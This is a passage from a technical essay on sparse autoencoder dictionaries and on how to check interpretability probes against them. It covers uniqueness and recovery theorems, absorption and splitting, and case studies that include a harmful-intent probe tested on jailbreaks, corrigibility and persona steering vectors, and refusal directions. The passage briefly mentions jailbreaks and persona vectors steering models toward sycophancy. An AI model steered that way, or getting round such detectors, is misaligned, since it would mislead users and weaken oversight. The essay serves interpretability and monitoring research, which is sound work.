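where the $M$ columns of $A$ are directions of length 1 and $z(x)$ has no negative entries and at most $K$ non-zero ones. Peng and colleagues call these directions and their strengths atomic. There can be many more atoms than dimensions, but $A$ must satisfy a further condition. For some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

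$$\lVert A v \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

To see why, suppose two different codes with $K$ nonzero entries each gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries, and $A$ would send it to zero, which would violate the condition. So each activation has only one sparse code in terms of the atoms.

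The atomic theory assumes only that some function recovers $z(x)$ from the activation, so the postulate doesn't require that a linear probe can read every atom. Garg and colleagues distinguished linear representation from linear accessibility in their earlier paper.

The uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, called richness. For every choice of $K$ atoms, there must be inputs that use only those atoms, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Now take any other dictionary that meets the same kind of condition as $A$ and reproduces every activation exactly. The theorem says that:

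- it must use at least $K$ latents on some input;
- if it has fewer than $M$ latents, it must use at least $2K$ on some input;
- if it has exactly $M$ latents and never uses more than $K$, it is the atomic dictionary in a different order.

If a network had a million atoms with at most 50 active at once, a dictionary with even one fewer latent would need at least 100 active latents on some input. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from their window might coin the word "sidewalktree". Describing a tree on its own would then take "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk", so the new vocabulary has as many words as the old one and makes descriptions longer.

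The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier example of coloured shapes, because that example isn't rich. No object is both red and blue, and "blue" and "square" always appear at the same strength. This is why latents for combinations could give a sparser code than latents for colours and shapes. If the strengths varied independently, a "blue square" latent would mix "blue" and "square" in the wrong ratio on most inputs, and one latent would no longer be enough. Whether large dictionaries should contain atoms or combinations therefore depends on how freely features combine and vary in real activations.

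The theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues say that such a strong conclusion might even count as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

### How common an atom must be

Real dictionaries are presumably much smaller than $M$ and reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. The tail mass beyond width $m$ is

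$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j.$$

Peng and colleagues prove that there is a constant $C$, independent of $m$ and $M$, such that a dictionary of width $m$ recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m).$$

An atom is recovered if some latent has nearly the same direction and fires above some threshold on nearly the same inputs where the atom is active. Recovery requires that the dictionary allow the correct number of active latents and that its error be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The atoms must also vary enough in the training data, with no atom always accompanying another.

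The main idea of the proof is to compare errors. A dictionary that kept the $m$ most common atoms and dropped the rest would have an error of at most $K\,T(m)$, so any near-optimal dictionary must have a similarly small error. Missing a common atom would add error roughly in proportion to how often that atom occurs, so a near-optimal dictionary must capture any atom that is common enough compared with the whole tail.

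The guarantee is weak for rare features. Suppose $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the theorem guarantees only the $\sqrt{m/C}$ most common atoms. Even if $C$ were 1, that would be 64 atoms for a dictionary with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. Extending the guarantee to the thousandth most common atom would require about a million latents.

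Simulations suggest that dictionaries do much better than this bound. In one simulation with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, about 95% of latents had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger dictionary. Whether a dictionary recovers an atom probably still depends on how often that atom occurs, though. If harmful intent is a rare atom, a dictionary may lack a latent for it simply because more common atoms use up the available width.

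### Parents and children

The recovery principle doesn't cover hierarchies, because "dog" is always active when "labrador" is. A second version covers families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A dictionary of width $m$ has room for $m/3$ complete families. It recovers all three activation patterns in a family if the parent's frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of the families that don't fit.

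This version promises the right activation patterns, but not the right directions. If parent $i$ has direction $a_i$ and child $j$ has direction $a_j$, then for any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Both sides use two latents that fire on the same examples, but on the right the child's learned direction is its true direction minus an arbitrary multiple $\lambda$ of the parent's. If the two true directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the child's true and learned directions is 0.71 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.45 for $\lambda = 2$. A probe that pointed exactly along the child's true direction could then fall below a cosine threshold of 0.7, even though the latent fires on exactly the right examples.

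Absorption is the same identity with a negative $\lambda$. The atomic theory rules this out by assuming that a child can be more strongly active than its parent. Subtracting a share of the child's strength from the parent's would then sometimes give a negative number, which a latent cannot produce. In Chanin and colleagues' first toy model of absorption, parent and child always had strength 1, so the subtraction never went below zero. The theory's prediction that parents survive in large dictionaries therefore depends partly on how strengths vary in real networks.

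Peng and colleagues explain splitting as a temporary stage. They call a learned direction that mixes several atoms a molecule, and give an example with atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog":

| Latents available | Best latent for "pet" | Cosine with "pet" | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 parts pet, 1 part cat, 1 part dog | 0.82 | Cats and dogs |
| 2 | Equal parts pet and cat, or pet and dog | 0.71 | Only cats, or only dogs |
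| 3 | Pet | 1 | Cats and dogs |

In a dictionary with two latents, neither fires on all pets, so the parent feature seems to have split. With a third latent, the dictionary can include the parent feature again. But this requires two latents to be active at once, so a tight sparsity limit can exclude the parent feature even when the dictionary has enough latents.

Molecules would also explain some latents with several meanings. In a dictionary with 4,096 latents, one fired on the word "transform" and also on a question about Autobots, robots from the Transformers franchise. Its direction was roughly a mixture of the directions of several latents in a much larger dictionary, including those for transformation, the franchise and electrical transformers.

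### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones, that dictionaries trained on different data will share latents, and that large enough dictionaries will recover both parent and child features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

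Of the latents in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every one of the five larger dictionaries. Matching by the correlation between activations gave 60% and 66%. The Gemini results also allow a comparison with changing only the seed:

| Width | Latents matched under another seed | Latents matched in every larger dictionary |
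|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

In dictionaries with 512 latents, many more latents disappear when the width changes than when the seed changes, as expected if many latents in small dictionaries combine several features. At 32,768 latents, almost as many disappear when only the seed changes as when the width changes, so much of the instability at that size doesn't come from splitting.

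More common latents were also more likely to persist. For widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time.

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, as a baseline. At most 15% of PCA directions had a match, and usually almost none did.

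The third test used three hierarchies: words and their first letters, cities with their countries and continents, and a taxonomy of about 123,000 species. For each category, the researchers picked the latent that best identified it and measured its F1 score on separate examples. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The result for continents depended on including a question in the text about which continent the city was in. Without that question, dictionaries of all widths failed to detect the continent reliably.

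The largest Gemini dictionary also contained 114,762 pairs of features that looked like parent and child, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns". A pair could meet the criterion even if the parent was absent from nearly 30% of the child's texts, so some absorption could remain in these pairs.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latents are arbitrary or only get narrower as dictionaries grow. They are a weaker test of the atomic theory itself, because nobody knows the constant $C$ or the number of atoms, so the theory doesn't predict whether 40%, 70% or 90% of latents should persist. The PCA baseline shows that some ways of choosing directions don't give stable results across datasets, but it doesn't separate features of the network from regularities in the text. Dictionaries for networks with random weights show that text has sparse structure of its own.

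When dictionaries for the two embedding models were compared at 131,072 latents, about 11,000 Gemini latents had a Nemotron counterpart whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more. These included latents for trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. Peng and colleagues speculate that some latents may describe the world, or at least human text, and not just one network. Such latents would be natural in an interesting sense, but two networks can encode the same regularity and use it differently.

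### How the latent for "a" was lost and came back

The clearest example of a returning parent is the latent for words that start with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. The table gives its recall on words with four different beginnings:

| Width | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
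| 131,072 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent didn't fire on most words beginning with "ab", while a separate latent fired on 87% of them. That latent's direction contained some of the general "a" direction, so this looks like absorption, although Peng and colleagues call it splitting. In the largest dictionary, the "a" latent again fired on almost all these words, alongside latents for the two-letter beginnings.

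The "a" latent's recall on "ab" words fell from 0.96 at 512 latents to 0.24 at 2,048, but its direction stayed almost the same, so a cosine would hardly have shown the loss. Peng and colleagues described the smaller dictionaries' latents as mixtures of directions from the largest one. The "a" latent's coefficient on the general "a" direction was 0.91 at 512 latents and 0.92 at 2,048. These coefficients are probably close to cosines because the largest dictionary's "a"-prefix directions are nearly perpendicular.

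The dictionaries in the table also differ in more than size, since the largest allowed four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in smaller dictionaries too, the curve showed no dip across the five widths they trained, though none of these had 2,048 latents. The parent may have disappeared because the sparsity limit was too tight, rather than because of the dictionary's size. This agrees with the finding that a low L0 makes latents mix features. Widening a dictionary without raising its L0 may therefore not bring lost parents back.

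Looser sparsity is worse in at least one respect. With 128 active latents, the share of directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary that persisted in all larger dictionaries fell from 73% to 59%.

### Where the theory may not apply

Safety researchers mostly probe the internal layers of models that generate text. An embedding is a model's final output, so no later layer uses it. Tests on embeddings can show that a code is economical and stable, but not that a network computes with it. Each embedding also summarises a whole text, whereas a residual stream has an activation for every token. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural place for further tests.

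The mathematical assumptions are also strong. Richness requires every combination of $K$ atoms to occur, which is surely not true of real text. The recovery principle requires exactly the right sparsity, although simulations suggest some tolerance. In those simulations, a sparsity limit that was far too tight reduced the stability of activations more than the stability of directions, so latents can keep their directions across dictionary widths and still fire on different inputs.

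Both theorems also cover only dictionaries in which small groups of directions are far from redundant. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* reports that little is known about whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions. It adds that an ordinary SAE's encoder is probably too simple to find the sparse codes that the theory of unique dictionaries assumes.

Dorrell's argument that an L1 penalty leads to splitting or absorption and the return of parents can both hold, because they involve different sparsity constraints. An L1 penalty grows with every unit of activation, so firing a parent alongside its child always increases it. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents to $K$, so a parent can fire without penalty when fewer than $K$ others are active. Their experiments used TopK dictionaries, which have such a limit. An L1 dictionary may never recover the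 parents, however wide it is.

The two theories agree about some features. Dorrell shows that an L1 dictionary can keep separate latents for features that vary independently, because each still takes its full range of values when the other is off. They disagree more about what happens as width grows. With unlimited width, Dorrell's optimal dictionary needs a latent for each ray of data, meaning each direction from a central point along which activations lie. For points arranged in a cross, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. But when many features combine freely at different strengths, nearly every input lies on its own ray, and the code with the lowest penalty becomes a list of inputs. Which features the most economical code contains therefore depends on what one chooses to penalize.

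### Features that are curves or surfaces

The linear representation hypothesis often combines the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of features. Representing the days of the week as a circle challenges the first claim, because a circle needs two dimensions, but not the second. If the network uses the whole circle as one feature, a list of single directions can't be the canonical set of features, even if it reconstructs every activation.

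Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study such curved features, or manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* An SAE may capture a manifold with a compact group of latents or tile it with many narrow ones, as in the earlier examples of circles. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar behaviour in an SAE trained on artificial data that included doughnuts, spheres and Möbius strips.

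Peng and colleagues reply that atoms can also produce curves. They took twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini dictionary and recorded how strongly each fired on the 366 dates of a leap year. They applied PCA to those twelve numbers, ignoring the latents' directions, and still recovered the curved arrangement of dates. They did the same for colours with eight latents, which also responded to ordinary text and to paintings. So correlated activations are enough to make a curve.

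This shows that curves are compatible with atoms, but not whether the network stores the atoms or the curve. If the network stored a true circle and an SAE tiled it, neighbouring latents would also fire on neighbouring dates, and their activations would trace the same curve. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also treats the interpretation of such circles as contested.

The postulate suggests one way to tell the two accounts apart. If $K$ is at least 2, no plane can contain more than two atoms, because three directions in a plane are always redundant. Non-negative combinations of two atoms cover less than half a turn, so under the atomic theory a full circle around zero cannot lie entirely within one plane. Atoms could still produce a ring if they had components outside that plane. Twelve month atoms would fill twelve dimensions, provided that $K$ is at least 6, so measuring how many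 dimensions the months fill could help decide between the two accounts.

### Choosing a width to suit the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary widths and using whichever works best for the task, such as probing or steering. A researcher can follow this advice without deciding whether canonical features exist. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about very wide dictionaries with a loose enough sparsity limit, which recovered both coarse and fine concepts in their tests. On their view, a small dictionary can still be the right tool for someone who wants only a few broad categories.

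The advice works less well for checking a probe. If someone tries eight widths and keeps the one where a latent matches the probe, the match is no longer independent evidence, because they used the probe to choose the dictionary. The width needs some other justification, possibly the concept's frequency. On the atomic theory, a feature found in one text in a hundred should appear at a much smaller width than a feature found in one text in a million.

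## How to check a probe against dictionaries

When a probe and a dictionary disagree, the cause may be the probe, the dictionary or the method used to compare them. Published comparisons include examples of all three, as well as close matches that turned out to represent something other than the intended concept.

### Steering vectors

The simplest way to break a direction into latents is to feed it to an SAE as if it were an activation and see which latents fire. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a direction for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. They took 340 pairs of prompts, one with a corrigible answer and one without, and averaged the differences between their activations in Gemma 2 2B. The two latents that responded most strongly to this vector fired at 95.0 and 36.3,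 but they also fired at 89.1 and 35.9 when the input was a vector of zeros.

The SAE's output mostly reflected its encoder bias. Ordinary activations have components that are present whatever the text, and the encoder learns biases that cancel them. The strongest latent has a bias of 86.2, which normally offsets a large negative component. Subtracting one activation from another removes that component, so nothing offsets the bias. Lengthening the resulting vector doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the component.

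The other problem is that an SAE cannot give a latent a negative activation. If a latent fires more strongly on the negative examples, as 51% of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt did, the difference contains a negative amount of it. The SAE can also activate the wrong latent instead. One latent that fired on the negative prompts had a cosine of −0.82 with another that rarely fired on either kind, so a negative amount of the first looked like a positive amount of the second. Comparing cosines avoids the bias problem but not this one, so a researcher could match the probe to a latent that fires on none of the labelled examples.

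Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and subtracting the codes, $f(x^+) - f(x^-)$. The SAE then encodes only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. But the result includes the errors of two reconstructions.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and train a small new SAE without a decoder bias on the differences. They report that a difference of means for unsafe answers included components related to refusing, and that removing those components changed the model's behaviour. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues used in 2025 to steer models towards traits such as sycophancy or "evil", are also differences of means. A persona vector could therefore combine several concepts, so a moderate cosine with each of several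 latents would not be surprising.

### Harmful intent, living rooms and full stops

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They tested it on datasets and jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in its training data. They also included harmful-looking text with a harmless request attached, such as one to list synonyms for its key words. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.999 on this new data.

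No single latent could fit even the training examples. A sparse probe on about 20 latents could, but it did worse than the full probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE reconstructions had also lost some relevant information. A full probe trained on them did almost as well on familiar data, but its AUROC on the new data was 0.04 to 0.05 lower.

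Smith and colleagues took the missing latent as evidence against SAEs, whereas under the matching argument it would be evidence against the probe. This result and similar ones elsewhere led them to put less effort into SAE research. The probe's success on new jailbreaks is a good reason to trust it as a detector, but it doesn't show whether the network has a feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues suggest that the probe may combine many concepts, or that the network has a few relevant features that the SAEs missed or distorted.

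Even a perfect dictionary might do worse in this kind of comparison. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Subhash and Josh, made this point about a larger study. If a concept consists of many features, or the network represents it cleanly only at another layer, a full probe can still add up many weakly related directions, which a sparse probe can't do.

That larger study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), collected 113 classification tasks and used validation data to choose the best method for each. Adding SAE probes to five standard methods slightly lowered the average score on test data. Dictionary width made little difference, but a higher L0 helped. We can't learn much about any one concept from these averages, but three of the individual tasks are useful here.

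One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it never fired on the French phrase, a failure that testing only in English would have missed.

Another task was to distinguish AI-written text from human text. A latent that fires mainly on full stops had an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often. A probe trained on this data could closely match that latent, and both would be detecting punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaw without an SAE when they ran a logistic-regression probe over ordinary text and saw that it responded most to punctuation.

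The third task, recognising grammatical sentences, had faulty labels. A latent for ungrammatical text conflicted with many of the labels, and 25% of them were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models (an earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement). The latent did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences than a probe trained on the original labels, although the two did about equally well overall.

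Similarly, Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before training the final probe, so the dictionary contributed to the probe's excellent score, even though the probe outperformed it.

### Alignment with a probe and effects on behaviour

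A latent can also match a probe without mattering much to what the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the prompt told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. They ranked 16,384 latents by $\lvert w \cdot d_i \rvert$, the size of the dot product between the probe's weights and the latent's decoder column, and again by how much a small change in each latent affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 of each ranking shared 22 latents, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

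Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed the answer for 13% of the statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing 16 random latents changed 1%. This comparison is slightly biased against the probe, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the answer. In a fairer test, removing 16 latents chosen by how much they contribute to the probe's score on actual statements changed 17.6% of the answers. That contribution depends on how strongly the latents fire. So the probe was a reasonable guide to which latents affect the answer, but only in combination with their activations. Many of the best-aligned latents probably fire too rarely or weakly on these statements to have much effect.

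Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, describes nearly the reverse. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B doesn't know the answer to a question, it either refuses or makes up an answer. Kazei found three directions that lead towards refusal, one each from a probe, an SAE latent and direct optimisation for the effect. They are 50° to 81° apart (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16), so no two match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet pushing along any of the three made most of the invented answers begin like refusals.

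Only about a third of those answers became real refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, gave the same proportion. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer opens, not the model's knowledge. The dictionary supports this reading because it breaks the direction down into one latent for the standard refusal opening and others for apology, official language and hedging. A researcher who called the opening latent "refusal" and matched a probe to it would have misnamed both the latent and the probe.

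The most careful comparison comes from particle physics. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studied a network that uses flashes of light in Antarctic ice to estimate where neutrinos came from. One latent fired on bright events with little noise, with an AUROC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after the researchers matched the events on other properties. A similar latent appeared at every width and sparsity they tried and with all four seeds, although with one seed it failed some of the tests.

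Removing this latent changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, about as much as removing unrelated latents (0.024°). Replacing the whole activation with its average moved the estimate by 56°. But when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a new output layer to predict the size of the error, that layer did depend on the latent. So whether a network "uses" a feature can depend on which output one measures.

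They also found that a linear probe could predict large errors with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed their tests for predicting them. They don't take that as evidence against the probe, and they warn that a concept missing from one dictionary may still be in the model. For example, they found no valid latent for detector depth at the last layer, but they found one with an AUROC of 0.986 at the second layer.

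### How much a match is worth

Suppose that 60% of real features match a latent and 20% of spurious directions do. These numbers are invented, but they make a match weaker evidence than the 90% and 5% used earlier. A match then multiplies the odds that the probe has found a real feature by $0.6/0.2 = 3$, and a mismatch multiplies them by $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. A starting probability of 50% would rise to 75% after a match and fall to 33% after a mismatch.

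Splitting lowers the first rate, and regularities that the probe and the dictionary both learn raise the second.

| Assumption | Real features that match | Spurious directions that match | A match multiplies the odds by | A mismatch multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| More splitting | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 |
| More shared regularities | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
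| Both | 40% | 40% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the comparison provides no evidence, even though 40% of probes still match a latent. For rare concepts, both match rates could be much lower, since most of the SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data missed nearly all the rare features. If 8% of real features and 2% of spurious directions matched a latent, a match would quadruple the odds that the probe had found a real feature, but finding no match would lower them by only 6%.

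It is tempting to multiply the evidence by trying more dictionaries. Three independent matches at the starting values would multiply the odds by 27. But dictionaries trained on the same activations tend to succeed and fail together. Suppose half of all real features have a latent in every dictionary, and the other half match any given dictionary 20% of the time. Suppose also that 15% of spurious directions follow a regularity that every dictionary learns, and the rest match any given dictionary about 6% of the time. The overall rates are still 60% and 20%. Three matches now multiply the odds by

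$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3}{0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.06^3} \approx 3.4,$$

hardly more than one match does. Three mismatches divide the odds by about 2.8, where independence would give 8. The extra dictionaries mainly establish that the matching latent is stable, which is worth knowing but is a different question from whether the probe detects the intended concept.

### Dictionaries trained with the labels

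Independence disappears altogether if the dictionary has seen the probe's labels. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, first train an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 and then reserve one latent for each of a list of labelled concepts, such as "birth city". Write $z_c$ for the activations of the reserved latents, $z_r$ for the others and $y$ for the label. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}\bigl(\text{softmax}(z_c),\, y\bigr) + \lambda_2 \lVert \text{corr}(z_c, z_r) \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}.$$

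The cross-entropy term (CE) makes the reserved latent for the labelled concept fire more strongly than the other reserved latents. The correlation term discourages the rest of the dictionary from carrying the same information, and the last term trains the reserved latents to predict the answer to the question.

Training a dictionary to give each concept its own latent works well for controlling a model. When Yang and colleagues swapped one concept's latent for another's, the answer changed as intended 94.8% of the time on their simpler task. But they point out that this one-to-one mapping comes from the training and may not reflect how the model itself represents the concepts.

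A match between a probe and such a latent is therefore almost guaranteed. If all the harmless examples are questions and all the harmful ones are instructions, the probe and the reserved latent can both learn to detect questions. Real features and spurious directions would both match nearly every time, so a match wouldn't change the odds that the probe has found a real feature. If a supervised latent also works on new kinds of examples, that is a reason to trust it, but the same is true of the probe, which is easier to test.

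The SAE that Hiramatsu and colleagues train on differences has a milder form of the same problem. The labels determine which activations to subtract from which, although nobody assigns the SAE's latents to concepts. If the positive and negative texts differ in style as well as content, many of the differences will reflect both.

### Setting up the comparison

A researcher should choose the dictionaries and the threshold before looking at any matches. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues chose their main dictionary by its reconstruction, sparsity and number of dead latents, without using concept labels. They also found candidate latents on one set of data and tested them on another.

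The set of dictionaries should vary in width because of splitting, in L0 because a very sparse dictionary mixes features, and in seed because some latents depend on the random initialisation. Training every combination of three widths, three L0 values and four seeds requires 36 dictionaries. Changing one setting at a time from a central dictionary requires only eight, but could miss a concept that appears only in a wide dictionary with a high L0. Neighbouring layers are also worth including, given how the depth latent disappeared.

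The method used to compute a probe's direction also matters. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives a medical example in which probe weights and contrastive vectors sorted a model's failures into three types with almost the same accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%). The cosines between the two kinds of direction were only 0.23 to 0.54. A check should therefore compare probe weights with a latent's encoder row and contrastive vectors with its decoder column, using signed cosines.

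Running the same comparison on concepts whose status is already known gives an estimate of the match rates. Probes for features that interventions have confirmed can be used to estimate the rate for real features, and probes trained on confounds, such as final punctuation, the rate for spurious ones. Two baselines help separate what the network has learned from other sources of matches. Untrained dictionaries of the same width control for the number of latents, and dictionaries for a network with random weights control for structure in the text.

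### Groups of latents and missed examples

If you look only for the single best latent, you will miss a concept that several latents share. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of latents by comparing how often each one fires on harmful requests the model refuses and on harmless requests it answers. It then separates the latents that several categories of refusal share from those specific to one.

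Choosing the latents with the best individual scores can give several that cover the same examples. Klotz and colleagues avoid this with a greedy search. They pick the latent whose firing best fits the labels, set aside the examples it covers, and pick the latent that best fits the remaining ones. They count the concept as present if any chosen latent fires, and stop when adding another latent does not improve the F1 score.

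Suppose a concept is present in 100 images. One latent fires on 50 of them, a second on 30 others and a third on 15 more, with no false alarms. The best single latent has an F1 of 0.67, while the group has 0.97. In the image models tested, groups of up to three latents beat the best single latent for every SAE design. The best results usually came from a selection score that favoured precision over recall, which makes sense because other latents in the group can fire on the images that one latent misses.

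A group of latents has more chances to fit the labels by luck, so the untrained dictionary needs to go through the same search. A better fit doesn't guarantee that the latents respond to the concept itself. For the bird photographs, dictionaries with better matching scores also tended to respond better when Klotz and colleagues edited a single attribute. For the everyday scenes, matching scores and responses to edits were almost uncorrelated for groups and negatively correlated for single latents. For a continuous family of latents, like the months, the subspace comparison described earlier works better, with a random subspace of the same size as a control.

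The next check, for a single latent or a group, is recall on labelled examples, since absorption can stop a latent from firing without lowering the cosine. It helps to calculate recall separately for each kind of example, because an overall recall of 95% could hide a complete failure on French prompts if they make up only 5% of the test set. A person should read the examples on which the probe and the latents disagree, because the label may be wrong, as with the ungrammatical sentences.

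### Removing the confound and removing the direction

None of these comparisons can rule out a confound that the probe and the dictionary both learned. The researcher needs new data without the confound, such as harmful and harmless requests with the same vocabulary, format and length. If a probe retrained on this data still points in the same direction and matches the same latents, the suspected confound was not responsible for the match. If the original probe's accuracy drops sharply on the new data, it probably matched those latents because of the confound.

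Another useful check is to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Kazei compared probes for refusal with the best of four classifiers based on the question's wording, topic and similar properties. The probe was more accurate by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, though the Llama difference was within the variation between test runs. All of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, so a probe could have scored well by detecting recent dates.

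The last test is to remove the probe direction from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. This is more demanding than adding the direction, which worked for all three of Kazei's directions even though they were far apart. It needs some care with probe weights. The usual method subtracts the activation's projection onto the weights, $x - (w \cdot x)\,w$. Take the earlier example, with truth along $a_1 = (1, 0)$, an unrelated feature along $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and probe weights $w = (0.8, -0.6)$. For $x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2$, the subtraction leaves

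$$x - 0.8\,z_1 w = (z_2 + 0.6\,z_1)\,a_2.$$

Truth is gone, but 0.6 of its strength has turned into the unrelated feature, and any change in behaviour could come from that. Subtracting along the pattern $a$ instead,

$$x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot a}\,a,$$

leaves exactly $z_2 a_2$ when $a = a_1$. The difference of means can serve as $a$ if nothing else differs systematically between the positive and negative examples.

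The effect of removing the probe direction is informative only when compared with a control, such as removing random directions that change the activation by the same amount. If removing the probe direction has no more effect than the control, the network may not use that direction for the behaviour being tested. Alternatively, the network may have a second copy of the information, or it may use the direction for an output that nobody measured, as with the neutrino model's estimate of its own error.
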